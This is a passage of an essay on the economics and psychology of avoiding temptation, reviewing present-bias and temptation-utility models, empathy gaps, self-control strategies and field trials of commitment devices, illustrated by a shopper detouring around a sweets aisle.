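Many people may be somewhere in between, aware of their bias but not of how strong it is. In this example, partial awareness can be useless. The shopper must believe her $\beta$ is below 0.6 to predict that she will give in. If she believes it is 0.7, she knows she is biased but still predicts that she will resist (6 − 0.7 × 10 = −1), so she skips the detour, as the naive shopper does.

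Even the sophisticated shopper can't rely on intending to go the long way. Once she is inside, the detour is worth −1 to her and the toffees +1, so she will abandon the plan at the door. She has to commit to the detour before she leaves home, perhaps by arranging to shop with a friend who will steer her past the cleaning products.

### How strong is present bias?

People's habit of putting things off is poor evidence that present bias is common. Someone who files her taxes on the last day may have been waiting for a free afternoon. Heidhues and Strack prove that if we see only when people finish a task, and they become more likely to finish it as the deadline approaches, we can always explain the pattern without present bias. In one of their examples, a person has no present bias, but an analyst who guesses wrongly about how the task's costs and benefits vary from day to day estimates her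 $\beta$ at between 0.56 and 0.82.

Offering people money now or later has a different problem, because someone who receives $50 today doesn't have to spend it today. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore studied when people chose to do tedious work, since people feel the effort while they work. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, did the same with 100 people over seven weeks. For the same pay, participants chose to do 10 to 12% fewer transcription tasks when the work started immediately than when it was for any later date. This implies a $\beta$ of about 0.83.

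Other estimates of $\beta$ are closer to 1. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, cites a meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer. After correcting for the tendency to publish striking results, they found no present bias for money and a $\beta$ between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort.

Reddinger suspects that the usual experimental method hides some present bias. Experimenters normally ask for many choices and carry out one at random, so each choice probably won't be carried out. In his experiment, workers divided 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays, choosing once two days before the first Wednesday and again on the day itself. He found no present bias ($\beta$ = 1.009) when each choice had a one in ten chance of being carried out, but $\beta$ fell to 0.581 when people knew that their choice would be. If this result replicates, ordinary temptations may be stronger than most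 experiments suggest, because they are both immediate and certain.

A mild bias can't justify much of a detour. Suppose the shopper's $\beta$ is 0.95 and eating the toffees would do her 10 units of harm later. She will give in only if they bring her more than 9.5 units of pleasure now, so giving in sets her back by less than 0.5. It would be foolish to take a detour that is 1 unit of trouble to avoid that loss. If she takes it anyway, either her bias about sweets is much stronger than most people's bias about tedious work, or she has some other reason.

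### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

In the present-bias model, a person who is sure to resist the toffees has no reason to avoid them. But resisting can be unpleasant, and *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) presents a model that includes this unpleasantness. In the paper's example, a woman prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch, but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. Even if she would order the vegetarian dish at any restaurant, she would rather go to a vegetarian one, where she doesn't have to fight the craving.

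They give each option two scores. Its *commitment utility*, $u$, is how good it would be if it were the only thing available, and its *temptation utility*, $v$, is how strongly it tempts her. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

She chooses the option with the highest total of $u$ and $v$. Her utility from the menu is that total minus the temptation score of the most tempting option, whether or not she chose it. If she chose something less tempting, the difference between the two temptation scores is the utility she lost by resisting.

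Suppose that fruit has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, while sweets have $u = 2$ and $v = 2$. If the shop sells only fruit, the menu is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5. If it sells both, she still chooses fruit, because 5 is more than 2 + 2, but the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3. She eats the same fruit in both shops and would give up as much as 2 to be in the first one. If the sweets tempted her more, with $v = 4$, she would buy them, because 2 + 4 is more than 5, and the menu would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as if the shop sold only sweets.

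An observer who looked only in her basket would see fruit every time and conclude that her detour had achieved nothing. Séverine Toussaert looked for people like her in a laboratory experiment, where participants did a boring task for money and were tempted to break off to read an intriguing story. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available, even though they expected to resist it. Almost all of those who were offered it anyway did resist.

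Gul and Pesendorfer's model also avoids a difficulty with Strotz's approach, in which the shopper wants one thing at home and another in the shop. It isn't obvious which preference we should use to decide whether the detour is good for her. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences don't change, so she would agree at any time that she is better off without the sweets nearby. This makes the detour easy to justify, but only because the model treats temptation as a burden on one person with stable preferences. It gives no independent reason to think that this describes Ulysses while he is shouting to be untied from the mast.

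Their model assumes *set betweenness*: if one menu is at least as good as another, then a menu combining them can't be better than the first or worse than the second. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini object that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, the shopper may not know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty. A shop with fruit and toffees might tempt her, and so might one with fruit and crisps, but a shop with all three is worse than either because it will have whatever she craves. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may sometimes be random or accumulate as options multiply, but they leave such cases out to keep their model close to the standard one.

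### When seeing the sweets matters

These models depend only on what the shopper can buy, so they don't distinguish between toffees on display and toffees in a drawer behind the counter. But if cues drive her craving, it should matter a great deal whether she sees them.

Laibson modeled this in 2001. When a cue has repeatedly accompanied some kind of consumption, the body starts to prepare as soon as the cue appears, much as a person's mouth waters at the smell of food. Going without then feels worse than it would have without the cue. Suppose the shopper's well-being is 0 if she never sees the toffees, −4 if she sees them and goes without, and −2 if she sees them and eats some, counting the later harm. Once she has seen them, eating some is the right choice, and she has no reason to regret it. In Laibson's model she has no present bias and never makes a mistake, but she would still do better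 to avoid seeing the toffees by taking a detour that leaves her at −1.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took a different view in a 2004 paper on addiction. They suppose that a person is usually in a "cold" mode, in which she weighs present and future sensibly. A cue can trigger a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever she would have preferred. Cues are more likely to trigger the hot mode the more she has used the drug, but she knows this and can choose a way of life that exposes her to fewer of them. Eating the toffees leaves the shopper 4 worse off overall (she loses 10 later, less the 6 she enjoys). If there is a chance $p$ that walking down the aisle will trigger the hot mode, she loses $4p$ on average by taking the short route, so a detour that leaves her 1 worse off is worthwhile if $p$ is more than a quarter.

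In both cue models, she can choose the long route after entering the shop, because she hasn't yet seen anything that would change her mind. This is closer to what she actually does than having a friend escort her. An economist could make the present-bias model fit her behavior by defining "now" as so short that toffees a minute away still count as later. At the entrance, she would then compare a loss of 1 from the detour with an expected loss of 2 from the short route, and she would take the detour by herself.

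A shopkeeper could help distinguish between the explanations. According to the cue models, the shopper could safely take the short route if the shopkeeper moved the toffees to a drawer behind the counter, where customers had to ask for them. Under present bias or Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she would be no better off as long as the toffees were just as easy to buy. If he instead locked them in a glass cabinet and refused to sell them, only Laibson's shopper would still have a reason to look away. Real shoppers would probably find both changes somewhat helpful, since asking for sweets is a nuisance and drug cues reliably increase craving.

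### Is the shopper maximising anything?

Proponents of shard theory have argued that avoiding the sweets aisle makes no sense for an agent who maximises some function of consumption, leisure and health. They are right if the function is fixed and covers nothing else, because walking past toffees without buying them changes none of the three, while taking a longer route to avoid them uses up leisure.

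But economists have found several ways to relax those assumptions without giving up maximisation. In the present-bias model, the weights she puts on now and later shift as time passes. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, options she doesn't choose can still affect her, and in Laibson's, the things she sees can. Bernheim and Rangel's shopper maximises only in the cold mode, but that is when she chooses her route. So the detour is evidence against a very simple maximiser, but it doesn't favour shard theory over these models. Bernheim and Rangel's two modes are quite close to the shard theorists' explanation, in which one influence is active while she plans and another takes over at the shelf.

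An economist who can add whatever assumptions a case requires may be able to explain any behaviour. The models are useful when they predict something new, such as the behaviour of Toussaert's participants, who wanted to remove a temptation that they later resisted.

### Alypius at the games

The shopper will take the detour only if she sees the danger. In his *Confessions*, written around the year 400, Augustine describes a friend who didn't see it. Alypius was studying law in Rome and detested gladiatorial shows. One day some fellow students dragged him to the amphitheatre. He told them they could take his body there but couldn't make him turn his mind or eyes to the show, and he sat with his eyes shut. Then a fighter fell and the crowd roared. Alypius was curious, and sure he could despise whatever he saw, so he looked. Augustine says he drank in the savagery and could not turn away. He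 later went back of his own accord and took others with him.

Augustine remarks that Alypius should have blocked his ears as well, which is what Ulysses did for his crew. Alypius had closed his eyes, but he didn't foresee that a noise would make him want to open them. He was also too confident about what would happen when he looked, and Augustine calls him bold rather than strong.

### The empathy gap

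The economist George Loewenstein argues that this kind of mistake is common. People in a "cold" state, when they aren't hungry, frightened or craving anything, underestimate how much a "hot" state will change what they want. People in a hot state wrongly expect to keep wanting what they want now. He calls this the *hot–cold empathy gap*, because people seem to understand their own future states about as poorly as other people's.

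Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested the idea on 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack to receive in a week, either fruit or something like a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. They also knew whether the snack would come after lunch or late in the afternoon.

| Share choosing an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Snack due after lunch | Snack due late afternoon |
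|---|---|---|
| Choosing after lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Choosing late afternoon | 44% | 78% |

The difference between the columns shows that people allowed for how hungry they would be. But their present hunger also moved their choices by about 20 percentage points, even though it should have been irrelevant to a snack they would eat in a week.

When the researchers returned, they let everyone choose again. About seven in ten of those who had picked fruit now took something unhealthy, while only about one in twenty switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the craving is but are willing to demand restraint only of their future selves. The researchers don't attribute the switch to unhealthy snacks to an empathy gap, because it also happened among people who were about equally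 hungry on both days. They say Ulysses isn't an example of an empathy gap either, since he knew that the song would change what he wanted.

The study can't show how many participants were like Ulysses, because nobody asked them to predict what they would choose if they had another chance. Some may have picked fruit a week ahead because they knew they would otherwise eat chocolate. Others may have believed that by then they would want an apple.

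Some apparent present bias may come from an empathy gap. In an experiment in Zhang's *Times Are Changing* (2021), people decided how to spread work over time while in different states. Their state when they decided affected their choices more than time discounting did. Estimates of their time preference differed by up to 44% depending on that state, even though the delays were the same.

### The restraint bias

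Loran Nordgren and colleagues argue in *The Restraint Bias* (2009) that people overestimate how well they can control their impulses, and so expose themselves to too much temptation. In one study, 72 students memorised strings of numbers for either a short time or long enough to tire them. The tired students thought they had less control over mental fatigue than the others did, and planned to leave less of the next term's studying to the last week (53%, compared with 59%).

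That result shows that people's confidence depends on their state, but it doesn't show which group was right, since the tired students might have been too pessimistic. To check, the researchers approached people going into or coming out of a cafeteria and let each choose one of seven snacks. Anyone who brought the snack back uneaten a week later could keep it and receive four euros. People who had just eaten were more confident and tended to choose snacks they liked better. According to Nordgren, 39% of them returned the snack, compared with 60% of the hungry people. With only 79 participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = .06).

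The researchers also changed people's confidence directly by giving 53 smokers a sham test and telling them at random that they had high or low self-control, as National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb* describes. The smokers could then win money by watching the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking, and the prize was bigger if they kept a cigarette closer. Those told they had high self-control typically held the cigarette in their hand, while the others left it on the desk. The first group was three times as likely to light it, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, that could mean nine smokers instead of three.

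The last study followed 55 people who had given up smoking for at least three weeks. Those who were more confident about their self-control made less effort to avoid smokers, and were more likely to have relapsed four months later. All four studies support the same conclusion, but they are small, and independent replications are hard to find.

### Do people learn what they are like?

Augenblick and Rabin measured foresight more directly, by comparing how much work people predicted they would choose to do with how much they chose when the time came. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, participants understood only 9 to 18% of their present bias. If the shopper, whose $\beta$ is 0.5, understood as little of hers, she would expect her $\beta$ to be at least 0.91. She would see the point of a detour only if she expected it to be below 0.6.

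Evidence from people offered a way to commit themselves also suggests that many don't know their own weaknesses. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied customers of two grocery delivery programmes who chose food in advance and could change their order later. About half accepted an offer to make their first choice binding, but those who had changed their orders more were less likely to accept it. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), borrowers could choose a loan with a fixed schedule of payments, and those who seemed more present-biased were no more likely to choose it. The pawnshop study measured present bias with hypothetical questions, however, which are a crude test.

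The failure may come more from poor self-knowledge than from poor reasoning. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) shows mathematically that a naive agent can become sophisticated in a finite number of steps, by repeatedly working out what her later selves would do and adjusting her plan. But she must already know how biased those selves will be.

Experience doesn't always teach people to predict their own choices. Nordgren cites a study in which most of the pregnant women who intended to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour, and those who had given birth before were just as likely to do so as first-time mothers. Payday borrowers seem to predict better. Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked customers of an American payday lender how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. Their average estimate was 70%, and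 74% borrowed again. Customers with little recent experience of such loans underestimated by about 20 points, while more experienced customers were about right.

Perhaps borrowers have an easier task because they can count how often they have come back for another loan, whereas a woman planning a birth has to imagine the pain. In that case, an empathy gap needn't stop the shopper from being sophisticated. If she has bought toffees on eight of her last ten trips down the aisle, she can make a good guess about the next trip even if she can't imagine the craving.

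## Do avoiding triggers and pre-committing work?

A shopper who knows from past trips that she will probably buy the toffees could take the detour around the aisle, bring only enough cash for her list, promise a friend £20 if she buys them, or just try harder to resist when she sees them. Psychologists have mostly studied how people handle temptations over a day or a week, while economists have run longer trials in which people lock up their savings or put their own money at risk.

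### Five chances to intervene

In *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, Angela Duckworth, Tamar Gendler and James Gross sort ways of handling temptation by when they take effect. Their *process model of self-control*, which resembles Gross's earlier model of emotion, describes how an impulse develops in a cycle. A person is in a situation, pays attention to part of it, appraises what she notices, and begins to feel like responding. The cycle repeats and the impulse tends to grow stronger, according to *MindHike, a Digital Coaching Application to Promote Self-Control*, which describes an app based on the model.

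The shopper can step in at five points. She can *select the situation* by taking a longer route that avoids the toffees. If that route is blocked, she can *modify the situation*, such as by asking a friend to walk between her and the shelf. Once she is beside the toffees, she can *direct her attention* to her shopping list. If she keeps looking at them, she can *reappraise* them, for example as something that will stick to her fillings. Finally, she can *suppress the response* by keeping her hands on the trolley while still wanting the toffees, which is what most people mean by willpower.

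Duckworth, Gendler and Gross predict that the earlier steps will generally work better, because the impulse is weaker then or hasn't started. They also think people underrate these steps. Someone who never sees the toffees never has to resist them, so she may not realise that the detour helped.

But the earlier steps require more foresight. A shopper who overestimates her self-control sees little reason to plan a detour, even if it would work. So it's worth asking how many people will use a strategy, not just how well it works for those who do.

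### Experiments with students

Duckworth, Rachel White and colleagues tested the prediction in 2016. They first asked high-school students how they dealt with everyday temptations, and the students rated changing or avoiding a situation as far more effective than anything they did later. The researchers then ran two week-long experiments, one at a high school and one at a college. They told one group of students to remove temptations from their surroundings and another to resist by willpower, and they gave a third group no strategy. Each group had roughly 50 students. The students told to remove temptations reported more success in meeting their academic goals. At the college, they also felt less tempted, which partly explained their success.

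Because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, this is better evidence than a survey of what successful students do. But the students judged their own success, and those who put their phones in a drawer may have felt more productive than they were. Telling students to resist temptation may also be a weak comparison, since most of them were probably already trying to.

Baldwin, Haimovitz and colleagues (2022), in *Self-control and SAT outcomes*, asked two national samples of American students how they got themselves to study for the SAT, a college admission exam. Students who used strategies such as planning did more practice and scored higher than those who relied on willpower, even after the researchers allowed for earlier test scores. The exam scores didn't depend on students' judgments of their own success. However, the students had chosen their own methods, so those who used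 strategies may have differed from the others in ways that earlier scores didn't capture.

### Do people with good self-control resist more?

Psychologists measure *trait self-control* with questionnaires that include statements like "I am good at resisting temptation". Yet *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) found that people with high scores spend less time resisting temptation than people with low scores.

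For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, carried a device that signalled seven times a day. At each signal, they reported whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour, how much it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, nearly half of which conflicted at least slightly with a goal. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of those they did.

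People with high trait self-control reported less conflict between their desires and their goals. When a desire conflicted with their goals to the same degree, they were also less likely to resist it. The estimated chance of resisting was 35% for people one standard deviation above the average in self-control and 42% for people one below. When they did resist, they weren't detectably more successful. A separate group of 69 people rated how problematic each kind of desire would be for the average person. Participants with high self-control tended to report slightly less problematic kinds, so they weren't just more relaxed about the same temptations.

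Hofmann and colleagues suggest that these people arrange their lives so that they meet fewer temptations. In 2015, Michael Ent, Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice tested this more directly. People with higher trait self-control said they did more to avoid temptation and, given a choice of where to work, were more likely to pick a place without distractions over a more appealing one. In *Beyond Resistance* (2026), Wenzel, Friese and colleagues call the evidence for such avoidance mixed and say that some of the studies were too small.

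In their own analysis, Wenzel and colleagues combined four daily-life studies with 559 participants. People with high self-control again reported weaker conflicts. They acted more often on desires that didn't conflict with a goal, but there was no detectable reduction in how often they acted on desires that did. This might be because they avoid temptations, but Wenzel and colleagues point out that it could also be a by-product of good planning or habits. Such people may also care more about meaning and productivity than about pleasure.

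One of those four datasets came from 159 first-year students at McGill University. For *What's So Great About Self-Control*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht had the students name four goals for the term, tracked their desires for a week, and asked about their progress at the end of term. Students who experienced more temptation made less progress. How hard they tried to resist made no difference, and the data favoured a model without an effect of resistance by more than 20 to one.

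That result is weaker evidence for avoiding temptation than it is often taken to be. If temptations derail the goals they conflict with, a student who is often tempted to skip studying, but seldom to skip the gym, should make less progress in her studies than in her fitness. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht found no such pattern. Students who were tempted more did worse on all their goals, so they may have been tired, unhappy or uncommitted in general. They did report feeling more exhausted, which helped explain their slower progress. The result is also less certain because about a third of the students didn't complete the final questionnaire.

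Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues found in *Saying “No” to Temptation* that people feel less tempted when they pursue a goal because they want to than when they feel they have to. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to eat less sugar might therefore experience fewer temptations and make more progress, even without avoiding triggers.

### The temptations nobody records

*Self-control in daily life* (Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2021) compared strategies for resisting particular desires. Over a week, 197 people, mostly undergraduates, reported 4,462 desires. When they could have satisfied a desire but tried at least slightly to resist it, they said how they had tried to resist.

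| Strategy | Share of resisted desires | Odds ratio for success |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the situation | 10% | 2.28 |
| Just using willpower | 21% | 2.28 |
| Remembering why it was bad | 17% | 2.11 |
| Remembering one's goals | 29% | 1.58 |
| Distraction | 20% | 1.42 |
| Promising to give in later | 27% | 1.38 |
| More than one strategy | 26% | 2.74 |

If someone would otherwise resist 40% of her desires, an odds ratio of 2.28 would raise that to about 60%, and one of 1.38 to about 48%. Willpower worked as well as leaving the situation, which contradicts the simple idea that strategies work better the earlier they are used. Some participants may have reported using willpower only because they had succeeded and assumed they must have used it.

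In the study by Milyavskaya and colleagues, people gave in to 58% of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 17% in the Würzburg study by Hofmann and colleagues. One reason for the difference is that Hofmann and colleagues counted a resisted desire as a success even when the person had no way to satisfy it. Someone who wants chocolate in a lecture hall but has none doesn't need much self-control. Another reason is that Milyavskaya and colleagues counted even slight attempts to resist.

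The comparison in the table leaves out the first step of the process model. "Leaving the situation" means leaving after the desire has begun. In about 9% of all cases, people had arranged their surroundings so that they couldn't satisfy the desire they felt, but they weren't asked about strategies in those cases. And if someone felt no desire because she had avoided the situation, she had nothing to report.

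Suppose the shopper takes her detour nine weeks out of ten and doesn't think about sweets in those weeks. In the tenth week, she goes down the aisle, wants the toffees and resists by willpower. Her record would show one desire and one success for willpower, but would not include the nine detours.

Williamson and Wilkowski (2020) partly avoided this problem by asking about goals instead of particular desires. In two studies, people repeatedly reported their progress on three personal goals and how much they had used each of the five kinds of strategy. Using each kind more was associated with more progress, although the results for suppression differed between the studies. But a low score for a strategy is hard to interpret, because someone might report removing no temptations when there were none to remove.

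The best strategy may also depend on the task. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* distinguishes conflicts about starting something, keeping going and holding back. For example, a runner who wants to keep going can't avoid his aching muscles, but he can concentrate on the rhythm of his steps. *Working from home during the COVID‐19 crisis* linked better job performance to one way of changing the situation and one way of thinking about the work, so neither end of the process model had a clear advantage.

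### Assigning people to different strategies

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare everyone they assigned to a strategy, including people who never felt tempted. In *Training self-regulation to promote healthy eating*, Lopez, Werner and colleagues trained 360 people either to change their surroundings or to think differently about food. According to a later review, both methods received some support, but changing their surroundings didn't work better than thinking differently about food.

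That review appears in *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026), which also reports a new trial with 156 German students who ate meat regularly and wanted to eat less. The students ate normally for a week, and then the researchers asked all of them to cut down for three weeks. One group received a daily tip about situations, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. A second received tips about attention, thoughts or willpower, a third alternated daily between the two kinds, and a fourth received only a reminder to fill in their food diary.

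Across all four groups, the share of main meals without meat rose from about 59% to 72%. It rose somewhat more among students who received tips, and most among those who received both kinds. The situational tips didn't work detectably better than the other kind, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage. The groups also didn't differ detectably in how much they reduced their overall meat consumption. Students who received no tips ate about 17 grams less per meal, compared with 14 to 21 grams less in the other groups. Joining the study, being asked to cut down and keeping a diary may have caused most of the change.

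Students who received situational tips rated them as more helpful and felt they had made more progress than students who received the other kind, but their diaries didn't show a clear difference. The same could be true of the 2016 experiments, where students who had changed their surroundings reported more success but nobody checked their reports independently.

This trial tested advice more than avoidance. The tip changed every day, so a student might read about vegetarian restaurants on a day she ate at home. The shopper's detour, by contrast, is one simple routine for a problem she has every week.

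### Does willpower run out?

A common argument for avoiding temptation is that willpower tires like a muscle, as Holton assumes. Psychologists call this *ego depletion*. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found that people who had exercised self-control on one task did worse on the next by about 0.62 standard deviations. But when 23 laboratories followed a common plan in 2016, the average effect was only 0.04. Kathleen Vohs led a 36-laboratory study, published in 2021, that found an effect of 0.06.

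Baumeister and Vohs (2016), who helped develop the theory, agree that it needs updating but think a revised version explains the evidence better than any alternative. The large replications used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show that a whole day of refusing biscuits has no effect. The McGill students felt more exhausted when they had been resisting a desire, but also when they were merely tempted. The detour doesn't depend on this theory, because even if willpower never runs out, the shopper may fail to use it when she sees the toffees.

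### If-then plans

Some people prepare for a temptation without avoiding it. An *implementation intention* is a plan that links a particular cue to a particular action, such as "if I see the toffees, then I will look at my list". Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, argues that the cue then brings the planned action to mind with little further thought. The plan works somewhat like a habit, except that the person has chosen the response in advance.

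In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. That average included many small studies. Sheeran and colleagues later combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome measured.

Plans seem to help most when someone would otherwise forget or put something off. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found that prompting American employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu vaccine raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%. But when Mariana Carrera and colleagues asked gym members to plan their visits for the next two weeks, planning did not lead the 877 participants to go more often.

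The results for eating suggest a similar limit. In a 2011 review, Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues found that plans increased healthy eating by about 0.51 standard deviations but reduced unhealthy eating by only 0.29. That may be because someone resisting a food has to carry out her plan while she wants to eat the food.

Benefits can also fade. In *Beyond Willpower*, Duckworth, Laibson and Milkman describe a study in which ten- and eleven-year-olds learned to picture the obstacles to a goal and plan how to deal with them. Their grades, punctuality and behaviour improved during one marking period but were no longer detectably better in the next.

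### Removing a trigger, an option or the reward for giving in

The shopper's detour removes a trigger, and bringing only enough cash for her list removes an option. Promising her friend £20 adds a penalty, but she still sees the toffees and can still buy them. Some measures combine these effects. For example, deleting a game from a phone removes both the icon and, until the owner reinstalls it, the chance to play.

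Reasonable evidence shows that moving a trigger away changes behaviour. In a 2019 Cochrane review, Gareth Hollands and colleagues found that people ate about 0.60 standard deviations less of a food when researchers placed it farther away. Most of these experiments involved snacks in a laboratory, and the reviewers had low confidence in the estimate. Distance makes food less convenient as well as less noticeable. The researchers also moved the food themselves, so the review doesn't show how often people would do this on their own.

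Removing an option can weaken the desire as well. Reuven Dar and colleagues asked 16 flight attendants who smoked to rate their cravings on short and long flights, when they couldn't smoke. Their craving was much stronger just before a short flight landed than at the same point in a long flight, but by the end of the long flight it was about as strong as at the end of the short one. Time without nicotine can't explain that difference, so the craving probably rose because they would soon be able to smoke. The study was tiny, but it suggests that a shopper with no spare cash might find the toffees less tempting than one with £5 in her pocket.

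Triggers that come from within are harder to avoid. *Beyond Willpower*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of a review by Duckworth, Laibson and Milkman, notes that cognitive strategies may work better for problems like anger or daydreaming. The father who has decided not to yell can't avoid ever getting angry with his children, but he could avoid discussing homework when everyone is hungry.

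Other people can also remove triggers or options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension automatically. In a commentary on the review, George Loewenstein argues that such changes may often do more good than teaching self-control. He attributes obesity mainly to factors such as cheap processed food and inactive work, and warns that treating it as a failure of self-control can blame the victim. That is a good reason not to expect personal strategies to solve obesity, but a shopper who wants to avoid toffees still has to deal with a supermarket that displays them.

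### Field trials of commitment

In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer some of its clients an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only special feature was the limit on withdrawals.

In another Philippine trial, which Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published in 2010, smokers could deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. The deposits penalised smoking without making cigarettes harder to buy.

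In research reported in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app for setting daily time limits on other apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day. Some people could also postpone a limit after a short wait, so for them a limit was closer to a delay than a block.

| Trial | Uptake | Effect of the offer | Persistence |
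|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin) | 28% opened an account | After a year, bank savings had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group | After about two and a half years, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant |
| Smoking deposits (Giné, Karlan and Zinman) | 11% signed a contract | 3 percentage points more passed the six-month test | A similar difference in a surprise test at 12 months |
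| Phone limits (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song) | 78% set limits that sometimes took effect | 22 fewer minutes a day on the targeted apps, or 16% | Lasted throughout the 12 weeks, while the limits were available |

The first two effects are averages over everyone who received an offer, including the majority who refused it. If the smoking contract made no difference to people who refused, the 3-point effect implies an increase of about 27 points among the 11% who accepted. That is a large effect for a group of smokers, and it lasted after those who passed the test had got their money back. But about two thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their deposits.

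The effect on savings also varied a lot from person to person. About half of the people who opened a locked account never deposited anything after the first payment, so a minority did most of the extra saving.

The phone limits attracted far more people, perhaps because they were free and users could loosen them for the next day. A stricter measure fared worse in a trial published in 2025 by Noah Castelo and colleagues, who asked 467 volunteers to block mobile internet for two weeks. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. On average, the volunteers still spent much less time on their phones while they were supposed to use the block.

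A trial that Scott Halpern and colleagues published in 2015 shows that a commitment programme can work better for people who accept it but help fewer people overall. They offered employees of an American pharmacy chain, and their friends and relatives, one of several programmes for quitting smoking. Some could earn up to $800 for quitting, while others had to deposit $150 of their own, which they could get back along with $650 if they quit. About 90% accepted the reward, but only 14% accepted the deposit. Among people who would have accepted either, the quit rate was about 13 percentage points higher with the deposit. But across everyone who received an offer, 16% quit for six months with the reward and 10% with the deposit, because so few people were willing to risk their own money.

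### When commitment makes people worse off

People who want to commit themselves can still choose a commitment that is too weak. In another Philippine savings trial, Anett John (2020) let people design a plan of regular deposits and choose their own penalty for missing them. Twenty-seven percent of those offered a plan accepted. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted, many soon after starting.

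John suggests that many people chose penalties that were too small because they only partly understood their present bias. Suppose the shopper, who gains 6 from eating the toffees now and loses 10 later, has a $\beta$ of 0.5 but thinks it is 0.55. She correctly predicts that she will give in, because 6 − 0.55 × 10 = 0.5. So she promises to pay her friend a fine if she eats the toffees. The fine would cost her 1 later, and she expects this to be just enough to stop her (6 − 0.55 × 11 = −0.05). But in the shop, eating the toffees still seems worth it (6 − 0.5 × 11 = 0.5). She eats them and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than if she had made no promise. Only a fine of more than 2 would have stopped her.

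John's data fit this explanation. People who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did were also less likely to default. A weak penalty is riskier than a weak attempt to avoid a trigger, because someone who gives in also incurs the penalty. If the shopper takes the detour but goes back for the toffees, she has wasted only a few minutes.

Carrera and colleagues (2022) raise a deeper doubt about what people mean when they ask for commitment. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer could never pay more, so choosing it seems to show that someone wants help to exercise. Many chose it, and it made them exercise more.

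But the researchers also offered people $80 if they went to the gym *fewer* than a certain number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They can hardly have expected to be tempted both to skip the gym and to go too often. Some may have misunderstood the offer, wanted to please the researchers, or chosen carelessly.

Demand for the contracts was also only weakly related to measures of present bias or of people's awareness of it. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of how much they overestimated their attendance, demand fell. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on average, and that paying members for each visit would have increased exercise by as much at a lower social cost.

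When someone pays to restrict her own choices, economists often conclude that she knows she has a self-control problem and wants to overcome it. The gym results weaken this inference and suggest that researchers should also check whether she would accept a restriction in the opposite direction. A single choice of contract also isn't very good evidence of which value she endorses.

Low demand for contracts is similarly hard to interpret. Some people don't expect to give in, while others may need the locked money for a hospital bill or dislike handing it to a bank. Many may already use a simpler method, such as keeping no biscuits in the house, and so have little use for a contract that fines them for eating biscuits. In the daily-life study, when people couldn't satisfy a desire, more than a quarter of the time it was because they had arranged it that way.

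## Is avoiding temptation real self-control, and when is it justified?

Someone who keeps no biscuits in the house probably eats fewer of them, but a sceptic could say that she has avoided a test of her self-control instead of passing it. Even people who think she is sensible might ask whether she should try to overcome her weakness instead of planning around it, and what entitles her to decide tonight what she can eat tomorrow.

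### Temperate, continent or neither

Aristotle describes two kinds of people who would leave the biscuits alone. The *continent* person has strong appetites for things he shouldn't have, but follows his reason. The *temperate* person doesn't have those appetites, so he has nothing to overcome. Aristotle calls temperance a virtue and ranks continence below it, because the continent person's desires still conflict with his judgement. Many people now admire the struggle more, and would say only the continent person shows self-control.

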